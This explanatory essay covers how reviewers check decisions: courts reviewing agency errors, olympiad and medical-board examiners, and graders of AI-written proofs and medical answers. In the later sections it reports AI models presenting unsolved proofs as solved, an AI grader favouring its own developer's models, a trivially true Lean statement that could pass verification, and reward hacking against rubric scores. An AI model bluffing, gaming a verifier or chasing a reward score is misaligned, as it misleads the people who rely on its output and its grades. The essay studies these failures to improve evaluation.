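In *Chenery in the Trenches* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2023), the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley reports that every federal appeal court upholds some flawed agency decisions when it is confident the agency would decide the same way again. Usually the agency has made a minor factual mistake. More controversially, courts sometimes excuse a serious error because the evidence for the result is so strong.

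The Supreme Court seemed to reject this practice in *Calcutt v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2023). The FDIC, which insures deposits and supervises banks, had banned Harry Calcutt, the former head of a Michigan bank, from banking and fined him $125,000 over a group of bad loans. The Sixth Circuit found two legal errors in the decision. According to Midpage's *Calcutt v. FDIC*, the FDIC had wrongly assumed that it did not need to show a sufficiently direct link between Calcutt's conduct and the bank's losses, and it had blamed him for too many of those losses. The Sixth Circuit upheld the penalties anyway because the record contained enough evidence to support them.

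The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in an unsigned opinion and sent the case back to the FDIC. Howe (2023) reports in *Justices rule on challenge to FDIC order* that even the government's lawyer had agreed it should go back. The Court acknowledged an exception for cases in which the law requires the agency to act as it did. But the exception did not apply because the FDIC could choose whether to punish Calcutt and how severely.

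Bagley objects that the opinion never mentions the instruction in the 1946 Act, but accepts that *Calcutt* may have been a poor case for excusing an error. The result seems right on the facts, because the FDIC might reasonably choose a smaller penalty if Calcutt was responsible for less of the damage.

### What *White Lion* decided

In *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Supreme Court admitted the problem was harder than *Calcutt* had suggested. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had told e-cigarette manufacturers that their marketing plans, which set out limits on sales to deter new users, would be "critical" to their applications. It then rejected two companies' applications for flavoured products without considering those plans.

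The FDA did not ask the Supreme Court to review the finding that this was an error. It argued that the error was harmless, because it had later considered very similar plans from other companies and rejected those applications too. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeal court, had rejected this argument because it understood *Calcutt* to mean that an agency's error is harmless only if the law required the same decision.

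The justices unanimously held that the Fifth Circuit had read *Calcutt* too broadly. They pointed to another exception, under which a court need not send a case back if the agency based its decision on many factual findings, only one was unsound, and that error clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the substance of the decision. They left room for further exceptions.

The FDA relied on *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), which applied the ordinary civil harmless-error rule to agencies, and argued that a challenger must prove that the error had a "substantial bearing" on the decision. The Court said this reading of *Sanders* "may also be excessive". It approved Judge Henry Friendly's view that courts should generally send a case back even when there is a strong possibility that the agency would reach the same result by other reasoning. It added that the FDA had cited no Supreme Court case that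 excused a legal mistake because of what the agency decided later.

The Court did not set a general test, and it left the Fifth Circuit to decide whether the FDA's error was harmless. The Fifth Circuit later told the FDA to "rethink" its repeated refusals of flavoured e-cigarettes, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*. The article reports a separate reason for that ruling, that the FDA had in effect made a rule without first inviting public comment.

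In *A Small Step to a Better APA* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2025), Bagley argues that the FDA's mistake was not a legal one, because no statute required it to review the plans. Bagley thinks the Fifth Circuit should excuse more errors, and doubts that this would make agencies careless, because they would still want to avoid being sued.

The FDA's later refusals are better evidence than a judge's guess, because they show what the agency did when it considered similar plans. But they are not conclusive, because the FDA had by then turned down other companies without looking at their plans, and approving a similar application would have made those refusals harder to defend.

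*White Lion* also shows how far courts trust the reasons an agency states. An internal FDA memo from July 2021 had called the lack of certain long or randomised studies a "fatal flaw" in an application, a stricter standard than the one in the FDA's public guidance. A later memo replaced it, and the Court presumed that the FDA was telling the truth when it said it had not relied on the first. The *Chenery* rule therefore holds an agency to the reasons it gave at the time, which may not be all the reasons it had.

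### Two questions a reviewer can ask

In the dispute over the ferry contract, the appeal court can uphold the result using the best argument available, even if the trial judge didn't make it. In the dispute over the permit, the court must decide whether the decision-maker had a good reason for the result, so a better argument from somebody else doesn't help.

Competition markers and medical boards are judging a person, so they also ask whether that person had a good reason for the decision. A patient mainly needs a diagnosis that evidence can support. If one doctor guesses the diagnosis and another confirms it with a proper test, treatment can safely start.

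## How examiners are trained, paired and overruled

Two careful markers can give the same work different scores under the same marking scheme. Olympiads therefore require two people with opposing interests to agree on every score. Large exam boards can't hold a meeting about each candidate, so they test their examiners, compare them with one another and correct the results afterwards.

### One script at the International Mathematical Olympiad

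At the IMO, the host country's markers are called coordinators, and each contestant's team leader and deputy also read the script. With six problems and more than 600 contestants, the two sides must agree on over 3,600 scores.

Chen was a coordinator in both years covered by *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025). The 2024 problem was about a snail crossing a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last has one hidden monster, no two monsters share a column, and meeting one sends the snail back to the start. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that always gets the snail across.

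The coordinators tried the problem themselves before writing the marking scheme, whose first draft took most of a day. They had not yet seen any scripts, so they could not tailor the scheme to a particular student, but they had to predict what contestants would write. In 2024 they could describe almost every strategy that achieves the minimum, so they knew roughly what a correct solution would look like. The official solution has an easier case and a harder one, and the scheme gave 1 point for the main idea of each. The coordinators found these ideas hard to define, and settled for clumsy but exact wording with an appendix of figures.

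The scripts arrived in the afternoon, and Chen read them from about 3 p.m. to 1 a.m. Contestants write in their own languages, but on this problem their drawings often made the argument clear. Most scripts earned 0, 1 or 7 points. Meetings with the leaders started the next morning. Leaders make the best honest case for their students, while coordinators try to give the same work the same score regardless of country. In several of these meetings, Chen mainly used the appendix to explain the two ideas worth 1 point.

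This arrangement is good at catching misreadings, because a leader who knows the language may find an argument that the coordinators missed. It also limits favouritism, since the coordinators have read many other scripts on the same problem. It is worse at catching mistakes in the student's favour, which a leader has little reason to point out, and it takes a lot of skilled labour. Chen gives no figures on how often a meeting changes a score.

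### Gaps in the scheme, and appeals

In 2025 Chen marked a problem about functions that take positive whole numbers to positive whole numbers. The problem calls such a function f "bonza" if f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)ᶠ⁽ᵃ⁾ for all a and b. Contestants had to find the smallest constant c for which f(n) is never more than cn. While preparing the scheme, the coordinators argued for a long time about a deduction that Chen thinks no contestant ever made. They did not prepare well for three things that contestants did write:

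- a proof that f(p) = 1 for large primes p, but only under an extra assumption
- a value of c that was too low because of a small, repairable slip in counting factors of 2
- an example function that was correct except for the value f(2) = 8.

The last error is easy to confirm, because setting a = b = 2 in the condition shows that f(2) must divide 4 and so cannot be 8. Deciding how many marks to deduct is harder. If the scheme has no rule for this error, coordinators at different tables may deduct different amounts.

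The scheme was also strict, and Chen several times called over the problem captain to assure a leader that this was intended. The captain could confirm that Chen was reading the scheme correctly, but that doesn't help a leader who thinks the scheme itself is unfair.

If the two sides can't agree, the dispute goes to the problem captain, then to the chief coordinator and finally to the jury of team leaders. No dispute in 2024 came close to reaching the jury. The European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) sends disputes that reach the final stage to a smaller body. *Guidelines for the Appeal Committee* describes a committee of seven leaders with varied language backgrounds, which can start work when the chair or deputy and four others are available. A member who brings an appeal steps aside and acts only as that student's leader. Both sides explain their views and propose a mark, and the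 leader translates the relevant parts of the script into English. The committee then votes, and the chair breaks any tie.

The committee must follow the approved marking scheme, and can depart from it only in special situations with permission from the chair of the jury and the chief coordinator. An appeal can therefore correct mistakes in how the scheme was applied, but will rarely fix flaws in the scheme itself. This is hard on a student with an unusual solution, but changing the scheme for one script would be unfair to everyone whose score the coordinators had already settled under the original.

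### Scripts with a known mark

The International Baccalaureate, which sets school-leaving exams around the world, makes one principal examiner responsible for the standard in each exam. Under its *Assessment principles and practices* (2020), the principal examiner decides how to award marks, and all other examiners must mark the same way. The principal examiner first marks a set of real answers. New examiners practise on some of these, with automatic feedback, and are then tested on others. Those who fail may not mark candidates' work.

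Examiners who pass continue to receive answers that the principal examiner has already marked, called seeds. The marking software mixes these at random with the other answers, so examiners can't tell which ones to take extra care over. A mark counts as accurate if it falls within a set tolerance of the principal examiner's, because two good examiners might reasonably give the same essay 29 and 30.

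Seeds are meant to catch drift, a gradual change in how an examiner marks. If an examiner has drifted so far that 30% of their marks fall outside the tolerance, they still have a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of passing five seeds in a row, and about a 3% chance of passing ten. If one answer in twenty is a seed, ten seeds come with 190 real answers, about 57 of which would have the wrong mark. A higher proportion of seeds would expose the problem sooner, but examiners would spend more time on answers that already have a mark.

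Seeds can't reveal a mistake by the principal examiner, because the principal's mark is correct by definition. An examiner who notices that the scheme undervalues a good answer, and marks it higher, will fail the seed. The olympiad is better protected against such mistakes, because a leader can at least challenge the coordinators' reading of the scheme.

Before releasing results, the International Baccalaureate also re-marks work by candidates whose grades look too low compared with their teachers' predictions. This check doesn't look for grades that are too high, and it offers little protection to a student whose teacher predicted a low grade. After the results, a school can request a re-mark and pays only if the grade stays the same. The American Board of Emergency Medicine told candidates for its old oral exam that they could not have their exams rescored, because the board had already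 verified every score (*2025 Winter Oral Certification Examination Scoring Frequently Asked Questions*, 2025).

### What 97% agreement means

ABEM had evidence that its examiners agreed with one another. For its October 1999 exam, it chose 186 of the 564 candidates at random and put a second examiner in the room for each of their six cases. The second examiner watched and scored the candidate without seeing the first examiner's scores, and only the first examiner's scores counted. No two examiners worked together more than once. Bianchi, Gallagher and colleagues (2003), in *Interexaminer agreement on the American Board of Emergency Medicine oral certification examination*, report three results:

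- The examiners agreed 97% of the time on critical actions.
- They agreed 95% of the time on whether a performance rating was acceptable.
- In 94% of 2,648 pairs of ratings, the two numbers differed by no more than one point.

These figures for inter-rater agreement are less impressive than they look if examiners find most performances acceptable. Two examiners who each rated 95% of performances acceptable at random, without watching the candidate, would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Statisticians often correct for this with a measure called kappa, which is 0 when examiners agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree:

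kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The table shows what 95% agreement would mean at different levels of leniency.

| Performances each examiner finds acceptable | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.90 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.84 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.47 |

Suppose the two examiners in the last row rate 1,000 performances. Each finds 50 unacceptable, and they disagree about 50, so they agree on rejecting only 25. Although they agree 95% of the time overall, each accepts half of the performances the other rejects.

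ABEM's overall pass rate was about 95% in recent sittings, but the rate for individual ratings in 1999 may have been lower, so the true kappa could be inside or outside this range. The one-point measure has a similar weakness, because a 4 and a 5 count as close even though only the 5 is acceptable. Still, the design was strong because examiners were paired at random and scored independently. ABEM made the method a regular check on later exams.

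Doctors can agree much less when they judge real care from records. *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* reports an overall kappa of 0.28 for 30 doctors who reviewed the same 319 cases.

### Correcting for harsh and lenient examiners

Examiners in Britain call harsh colleagues hawks and lenient ones doves. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* describes a hawk in the British physicians' exam in the 1970s. In this examiner's group, 46.3% of candidates passed, compared with 66.0% of other candidates.

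ABEM corrects its new exam for such differences after each sitting, according to ABEM's *Certifying Exam Frequently Asked Questions*. It uses a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the effects of the candidate, the case and the examiner separately. Yeates and McCray (2024), in *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, give the general formula:

log(Pₖ ÷ Pₖ₋₁) = ability − difficulty − severity − Fₖ

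Here Pₖ is the probability that the candidate gets score k, and Fₖ reflects how hard it is to move up from the score below. If ability, difficulty and Fₖ cancel out, the candidate has a 62% chance of getting the higher of the two scores from a lenient examiner with a severity of −0.5, and a 38% chance from a harsh examiner with a severity of +0.5. The model uses the actual scores to estimate each examiner's severity, then calculates what the candidate would have got from an average examiner.

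This works only if different examiners score some of the same performances. If one group of examiners sees only the candidates at one site, low scores there could mean harsh examiners or weak candidates. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability*, had examiners at an English medical school score the same videos. The exam had 113 students and eight groups of examiners. For students of equal ability, the harshest group would have given an average of 18.6 out of 27 and the most lenient 20.5. Correcting for this would have changed the pass or fail result of between 1 and 18 students, depending on the pass mark. Examiners who watched the videos during the exam needed an extra 40 minutes per session.

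Yeates and colleagues could not check whether the corrected scores were more accurate, because nobody knows a real student's true score. So Yeates and McCray simulated exams in which they set the true scores. When examiners at two schools differed greatly in severity, the correction reduced error by up to 71%. When the schools did not differ, it barely helped or made the scores worse, because it was partly correcting for random noise. A board should therefore look for evidence of a real difference before it changes anyone's score.

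Having each candidate meet many examiners is a simpler remedy. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) analysed 142,030 marks from the British physicians' exam and found that differences in examiners' severity explained about 12% of the variation. But according to a later study, *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners*, these differences had little effect on final results because each candidate met ten examiners. Using more examiners takes more of their time, but correcting marks takes time too. The American obstetrics board, ABOG, needs six weeks to analyse its grades before it can release results.

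The correction also misses some kinds of favouritism, because an examiner who is harsh to women and equally lenient to men may look average overall. According to Gorgas and Ankel, ABEM planned to have extra reviewers for its new exam check the cases it considers most open to bias, as well as a random sample of all cases. The random sample can reveal bias where nobody expected it, though Gorgas and Ankel don't say how large it will be. ABEM also planned to have senior examiners on site to coach the others.

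### Whether a reviewer should know the result

All these checks compare examiners with one another, so they can miss a bias that every examiner shares. One such bias is judging a decision by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose a heart operation that could relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life but killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points.

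The students knew the risks the doctor had known, so the result was no further evidence of how good the decision was. When Baron and Hershey asked eight of them whether the result should count, seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people, having published their plan in advance. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could remember an earlier rating and repeat it. The doctor's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. The effect size was 1.10, so the gap was slightly larger than the typical spread of ratings within a group. When the patient made the decision, the effect size was 0.77. The original experiment's effect sizes were 0.53 and 0.21, but the two designs differ too much for a direct comparison.

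Most people in the newer study thought the result should count, so they were being consistent when it affected their ratings. Only 44 thought it should not, and their ratings still showed an effect of 0.64, with a wide margin of error (0.21 to 1.08). Nobody rated the decision without knowing the result, so the experiment can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

Knowing the outcome affects experienced teachers' scores too. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 Dutch supervisors of trainee family doctors scored written accounts of a trainee's diagnostic decisions. The accounts differed only in a final sentence about what happened to the patient. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, on a scale where 5 or less is insufficient.

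A medical examiner should score the reasoning before learning what happened to the patient. Similarly, judges were better at setting aside a coerced confession when asked for a verdict without it. This is easy in a written exam but harder in a live simulation, where the examiner watches the patient recover or get worse.

Baron and Hershey point out that results are useful evidence when the reviewer doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew, so a hospital investigating a death may have to start from the result.

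## Grading proofs written by AI

To test whether an AI model can write proofs, researchers usually grade its work by olympiad rules, because these give little credit for a lucky answer. Most models scored close to zero under these rules in early 2025, and several had earned full marks by July 2026. Grading is now the harder problem, since models write proofs much faster than experts can read them.

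### From 5% to full marks

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave eleven models the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad and began marking within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried every problem four times. Four experts, all with experience of national olympiad teams or the selection for them, marked the solutions, and two of them read each one independently. The US olympiad publishes no marking scheme, so they wrote their own and practised on three problems from 2024.

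The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. That score may be inflated, because the model came out after the problems were public. Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always presented the problem as solved, so markers could not use a model's confidence to judge whether its proof was correct.

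Training on final answers can spoil a proof. Problem 5 asked for every whole number k that makes a certain expression a whole number in all cases. The model QwQ worked out that all even numbers qualify, then gave 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training in which models learn to put a single answer in a box. QwQ got no points in any of its four attempts at the problem.

At the IMO that July, publicly available models scored below 40%, according to *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competitions. Google and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 with their own systems, as Richard Chen (2026) recalls in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, but different people marked their proofs. Google DeepMind had entered officially, and IMO coordinators marked its proofs by the same criteria as the students' (Google DeepMind, 2025). OpenAI did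 not enter, and had three former IMO medallists mark each proof independently, according to AFP (2025). The IMO's president warned that the organisers could not verify how much computing power the models had used or whether people had helped them. Even official marking can therefore establish only the quality of a proof, not how the company produced it.

In 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their AI systems had earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a score that only seven of the 666 students achieved. Xiaohongshu said the IMO's organisers had graded its solutions, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

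An official entry built on NVIDIA's Nemotron models scored lower, but it is more useful for studying graders because its developers published their own AI graders' estimates beside the official marks. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 30 points, one above the gold boundary, with 7 on four problems and 1 on each of the other two.

Those two single points show how much a total depends on the marking rule. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter standard for the same six problems, under which a complete proof earns 7 points and a proof missing any essential step earns 0. A second AI model audited each proof, and three past medallists reviewed the audits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 met this standard on all six problems, but the Nemotron entry would have dropped to 28 points and missed gold.

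### Right answers and acceptable proofs

Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, introduced IMO-Bench, which Google DeepMind used while preparing for the 2025 IMO. It has three parts:

- IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems with short answers. An AI grader compares the final answer with the correct one and ignores the reasoning.
- IMO-ProofBench has 60 problems, half basic and half advanced, that require a full proof. Human experts mark the proofs.
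- IMO-GradingBench has 1,000 AI solutions to the advanced problems, each with an expert's mark. The model being tested has to judge how good each solution is.

The experts use the IMO's seven-point scale. Their guidelines suggest only four marks (7, 6, 1 and 0), but the experts may give any whole number from 0 to 7.

The table gives some of the 2025 results.

| Model | Right answers | Points for basic proofs | Points for advanced proofs |
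|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (the IMO version) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |

The gap between the answer and proof columns is only a rough measure of bad reasoning behind right answers, because the two columns use different problems. Difficulty explains only part of the gap. About 29% of the answer problems are as hard as the hardest IMO problems, compared with roughly a third of the advanced proof problems. That difference is too small to account for a drop like GPT-5's, from 65.6% to 20.0%.

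Memorization may explain some of the rest. The answer problems are altered versions of old competition problems, while 18 of the 30 advanced proof problems are new. A stronger version of Grok 4 got 76.2% of the points on problems from the 2025 US olympiad but only 11.1% on the new ones. Three failures to respond, which counted as zeros, contributed to its low scores. Proof marking can't correct for memorization, since a memorized proof earns the same marks as a new one.

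Luong and colleagues also give an example where the answer and the proof come from the same problem. It asks for every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies

g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x.

OpenAI's o3 assumed that g is a straight line, g(x) = ax + b. This forces b = 0 and a² = a + 20, so a is 5 or −4, and only 5 gives an increasing function. The model then gave g(x) = 5x as the unique solution. The answer is correct, but o3 never ruled out functions that are not straight lines, which is the hard part of the problem. Its solution would get full marks if only the answer were graded, but Luong and colleagues expect it would get few or none in a proof competition.

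Some problems were revised to make their answers harder to guess. In one original problem, the task was to decide whether a certain equation has infinitely many solutions for some whole number n, so a model could simply answer yes. In the revised version, the task is to find the smallest such n, which is 3. A model might still guess that, but other revised problems have answers like 1,012.

### Why one study found almost no gap

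Wang and colleagues found that correct mathematical answers almost never came with invalid reasoning, which seems to conflict with these results. But they used MATH-500, whose competition problems are much easier and have short answers. Petrov and colleagues describe the collection MATH-500 comes from as effectively solved by 2025.

A model reasons soundly on most easy problems, so it has few chances to get one right by luck. Suppose it reasons soundly on 95 of 100 easy problems and guesses correctly on one in 50 of the others. It will average 0.1 lucky answers and 95 sound ones. Now suppose it reasons soundly on 20 of 100 olympiad problems and guesses correctly on a quarter of the other 80. Half of its 40 right answers will lack a proof. These figures are invented, but they show that both findings can be true of the same model.

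Wang and colleagues explain their result by the large number of possible answers. This explanation works for a calculation but less well for an olympiad problem like the one about g, where trying the simplest kind of function finds the answer. A model can then skip proving that no other function works without changing its answer.

The studies also used different standards of rigour. Wang and colleagues had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare each solution with a correct one. Human olympiad markers look for gaps and would penalise a missing case that such a comparison might not reveal. The true rate of invalid reasoning on MATH-500 may therefore be somewhat higher than Wang and colleagues found, though probably still low.

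Many olympiad problems state the result and ask only for a proof, so a model that fails one has not given a right answer. Low proof scores therefore do not always mean that right answers came from bad reasoning. The best evidence of a gap between answers and reasoning comes from studies that check the answer and the proof on the same problem, as Mahdavi and colleagues did with o1.

### How well AI graders match human markers

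AI models are very good at comparing final answers. Luong and colleagues' answer grader agreed with people on 791 of 800 answers. Marking proofs is much harder, and early AI graders were far too generous. Petrov and colleagues gave three of them the marking scheme and a correct solution. One, OpenAI's o3-mini, gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while people gave them 0.9. OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the human marks overall, but it favoured OpenAI's models, giving them 41.3% more points.

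Luong and colleagues built a better proof grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across 14 public models, the correlation between its average scores and the human ones was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones, out of a maximum of 1. But a grader can get a model's average exactly right and still misgrade every proof, if it gives half of them a point too many and the other half a point too few.

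In the IMO-Bench grading test, models grade one solution at a time without a marking scheme or correct solution. They sort the solutions into four categories of roughly equal size, so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best of the five models was right 54.0% of the time. AI graders may therefore be good enough to rank models but much too unreliable to decide whether a particular proof is correct.

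In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in October 2026. They created 48 scripts by planting errors in correct solutions from the 2025 US olympiad, with the errors chosen to lower the score by a set number of points. They measured agreement with a version of kappa that counts a three-point disagreement as nine times as serious as a one-point disagreement.

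Two human experts reached 0.76 on this measure. They gave the same mark to 58% of the scripts and were within a point of each other on 85%. None of the 14 models in the main comparison reached 0.70, a common minimum for automated marking in education, even with a marking scheme and a correct solution. Without the scheme and solution, the best model reached 0.53.

Ospanov and colleagues also tried a different way of grading. The model first writes a case for each mark from 0 to 7. Then, in each of 16 rounds, it picks a mark that has rated well or that it has seldom examined, and rates how fair the case for that mark is. After the last round it settles on a mark. The table compares this method with a vote among 16 ordinary attempts.

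| AI grader | Kappa, by vote | Average error, by vote | Kappa, arguing each mark | Average error, arguing each mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.66 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | +1.38 | 0.63 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | +1.81 | 0.57 | −0.98 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | +2.15 | 0.35 | +0.20 |

Under the ordinary vote, three of the four graders were too generous by more than a point, and only DeepSeek was too harsh. Making them consider every mark removed most of this generosity, although Qwen became too harsh. Kimi's average error almost disappeared while its agreement stayed poor, so the marks it set too high and too low were mostly cancelling out. The scripts cover just six problems, and the size of these errors may be out of date because stronger models are now available.

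Developers can make AI graders safer by requiring many of them to agree. The Nemotron system accepted a proof only if two versions of the model, grading it eight times each, judged it complete and correct all 16 times. Moshkov and colleagues tested this rule on 300 proofs, counting a proof as correct if a jury of three models from other companies gave it 7 points.

The rule rejected 81.3% of the correct proofs and accepted 1.1% of the incorrect ones. This strictness makes sense because the system can still improve a correct proof it has rejected, but it stops searching once it accepts a proof, even a wrong one. When only 14 of the 16 judgments had to agree, the system accepted 17.0% of the incorrect proofs.

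The figure of 1.1% understates the risk, because the system accepted only 25 proofs and two of them, or 8%, were incorrect. One had a minor slip and got 6 from the jury. The other got 0 because it relied on a false claim about symmetry and a counterexample disproved its answer. Three versions of the Nemotron model had each graded this second proof eight times, and they gave it full marks all 24 times.

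The jury may also have missed errors. At the IMO, the system's own graders and the jury both estimated its score at about 32, two points above the official result. The difference came entirely from the two unsolved problems, on which the AI graders gave about 4 points in total and the official markers gave 2. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that the models share a blind spot, which asking more models to grade would not remove.

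### What a computer can check

A computer can check a proof completely if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean. The program tests every step against fixed rules, so an author can't skip a difficult step by calling it obvious. The proof either passes or fails, with no partial credit. A solution with one small case missing might get 5 or 6 from an olympiad marker, but it fails in Lean. Petrov and colleagues consider this too harsh on work that is mostly correct. A marker could give points for each intermediate result that passes, but someone would again have to decide how many points each deserves.

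Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. For the problem about g, the formal statement might be that the solutions are exactly the functions in a set S, with the solver choosing S. A solver could define S as "all functions that satisfy the conditions". Lean would then accept the proof, because the statement would be trivially true, even though the solver hadn't found 5x. A translator might also add contradictory conditions by mistake, and then any conclusion would follow from them.

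*Magenta* (2026) describes a system that tried to catch such mismatches at the 2026 IMO. After a proof passed in Lean, an AI judge compared the original problem and the written solution with the formal version, and rejected the solution if the formal version differed in substance or left out part of the argument. This check again relies on an AI grader that can make mistakes, though comparing two versions is probably easier than finding a subtle gap in a long proof. A former IMO medallist also marked the solutions independently. Someone who understands the problem still needs to read the formal statement, but doesn't have to check the thousands of lines that may follow it.

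Much of the mathematics written by AI has no formal version, meaning proof code that a computer can check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on unsolved problems, written by an unreleased model, and withdrew three a day later over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with such code, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) by the Xena Project, which encourages mathematicians to use the proof assistant Lean.

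That leaves about 400 manuscripts for people or AI graders to read. Ospanov's AI graders did worst when they had no official solution or marking scheme, and unsolved problems have neither. Mathematicians can do the grading, as they did in First Proof, a test of research-level problems that Nature covered in June 2026, but specialists have to spend time on each proof.

Partial credit is also less useful for research. An olympiad marker might deduct one point for a sign error that the student could easily repair. In a research paper, the same error can make the theorem false, and other mathematicians may build on the theorem before anyone notices the error.

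### A correct proof that its author cannot explain

A paper's author may not understand its proof, even if the proof is correct. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee's experimental rules for the 2027 conference, set out in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), require each submission to include a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, so the video is not meant to show who found the proof.

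A good explanation can't replace a check of the proof. Alfred Kempe could presumably have given a clear talk about his flawed proof of the four-colour theorem. A Lean check would have exposed the error, but it would not have shown whether Kempe understood the argument.

The video is a fairly weak test of understanding, because an author can rehearse a script that an AI model wrote. Live questions would be harder to prepare for. In the American emergency medicine exam, for example, an examiner can ask candidates to justify a decision they have just made. But questioning an author of every paper would take far more time. And a reader who only wants to use the theorem just needs a correct proof.

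## Scoring AI answers with rubrics and training on the scores

No program can check medical advice the way Lean checks a proof. Researchers who test AI models on medicine therefore either use multiple-choice questions and score only the answer, or write a rubric. Developers also use rubric scores as rewards in training, and a model can then learn to raise its score without giving better answers.

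### Right diagnoses with flawed rationales

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V on 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with five possible answers. GPT-4V was an early OpenAI model that could read images. It got 81.6% right, against 77.8% for physicians who could not look anything up, a difference that could be due to chance. The model also had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and explain its reasoning in separate sections, and a physician marked each one.

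GPT-4V's explanations had a flaw in at least one section for 35.5% of the questions it answered correctly. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of its correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one case, it correctly chose malignant syphilis but did not recognise that the two skin lesions in the picture had the same cause.

Some of these flaws may be small, because physicians could mark a section "partially correct" for missing a minor detail. The figure for images is also the least certain. When a second physician marked 34 of the quizzes, the two agreed less on the image descriptions (kappa 0.47) than on the reasoning (0.70). But physicians who answered more quizzes correctly tended to find more flaws, so weaker physicians may have missed some.

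GPT-4V is long out of date. For *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested ten newer models, including ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on low back pain in November 2025. The models did well on written questions, and 88.4% of their 1,816 recommendations were accurate. On three cases where they had to interpret scans alone, they averaged only 1.70 on a scale from 1 to 4.

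In two other cases the models also received the patient's history and test results, and they averaged 3.35 out of 5. One patient had ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, and the notes included a positive blood test for a genetic marker linked to it. Most models named the disease, but they tended to miss the secondary diagnoses, which depended on the scan.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models based their diagnoses on the text rather than the picture. The pattern fits that conclusion, but it comes from five image cases that the researchers chose to be difficult. Removing the scan and checking whether the diagnosis changes would be a more direct test. Still, a grader who checked only the main diagnosis in the spondylitis case could easily have believed that the models had read the scan.

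### How a medical rubric becomes a score

A rubric can give most of its points for the reasoning. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six cases in an hour. In each case, the final diagnosis was worth up to 2 points, and findings for and against three possible diagnoses were worth up to 12. Physicians could earn points for findings by reasoning well about a wrong diagnosis, much like follow-through credit in school exams.

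Physicians with ordinary reference sources had a median score of 74%, and those who could also use GPT-4 scored 76%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but it may not be that much better at diagnosis, because a rubric that gives most of its points for listing findings may favour a model that writes full lists quickly. The graders agreed reasonably well, with a kappa of 0.66.

HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, has a separate rubric for each conversation. Physicians wrote the criteria and gave each a number of points, which is negative for things an answer should not do. An AI evaluator then decides which criteria apply to the answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula:

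score = sum of the points for all criteria that apply ÷ sum of the positive points available

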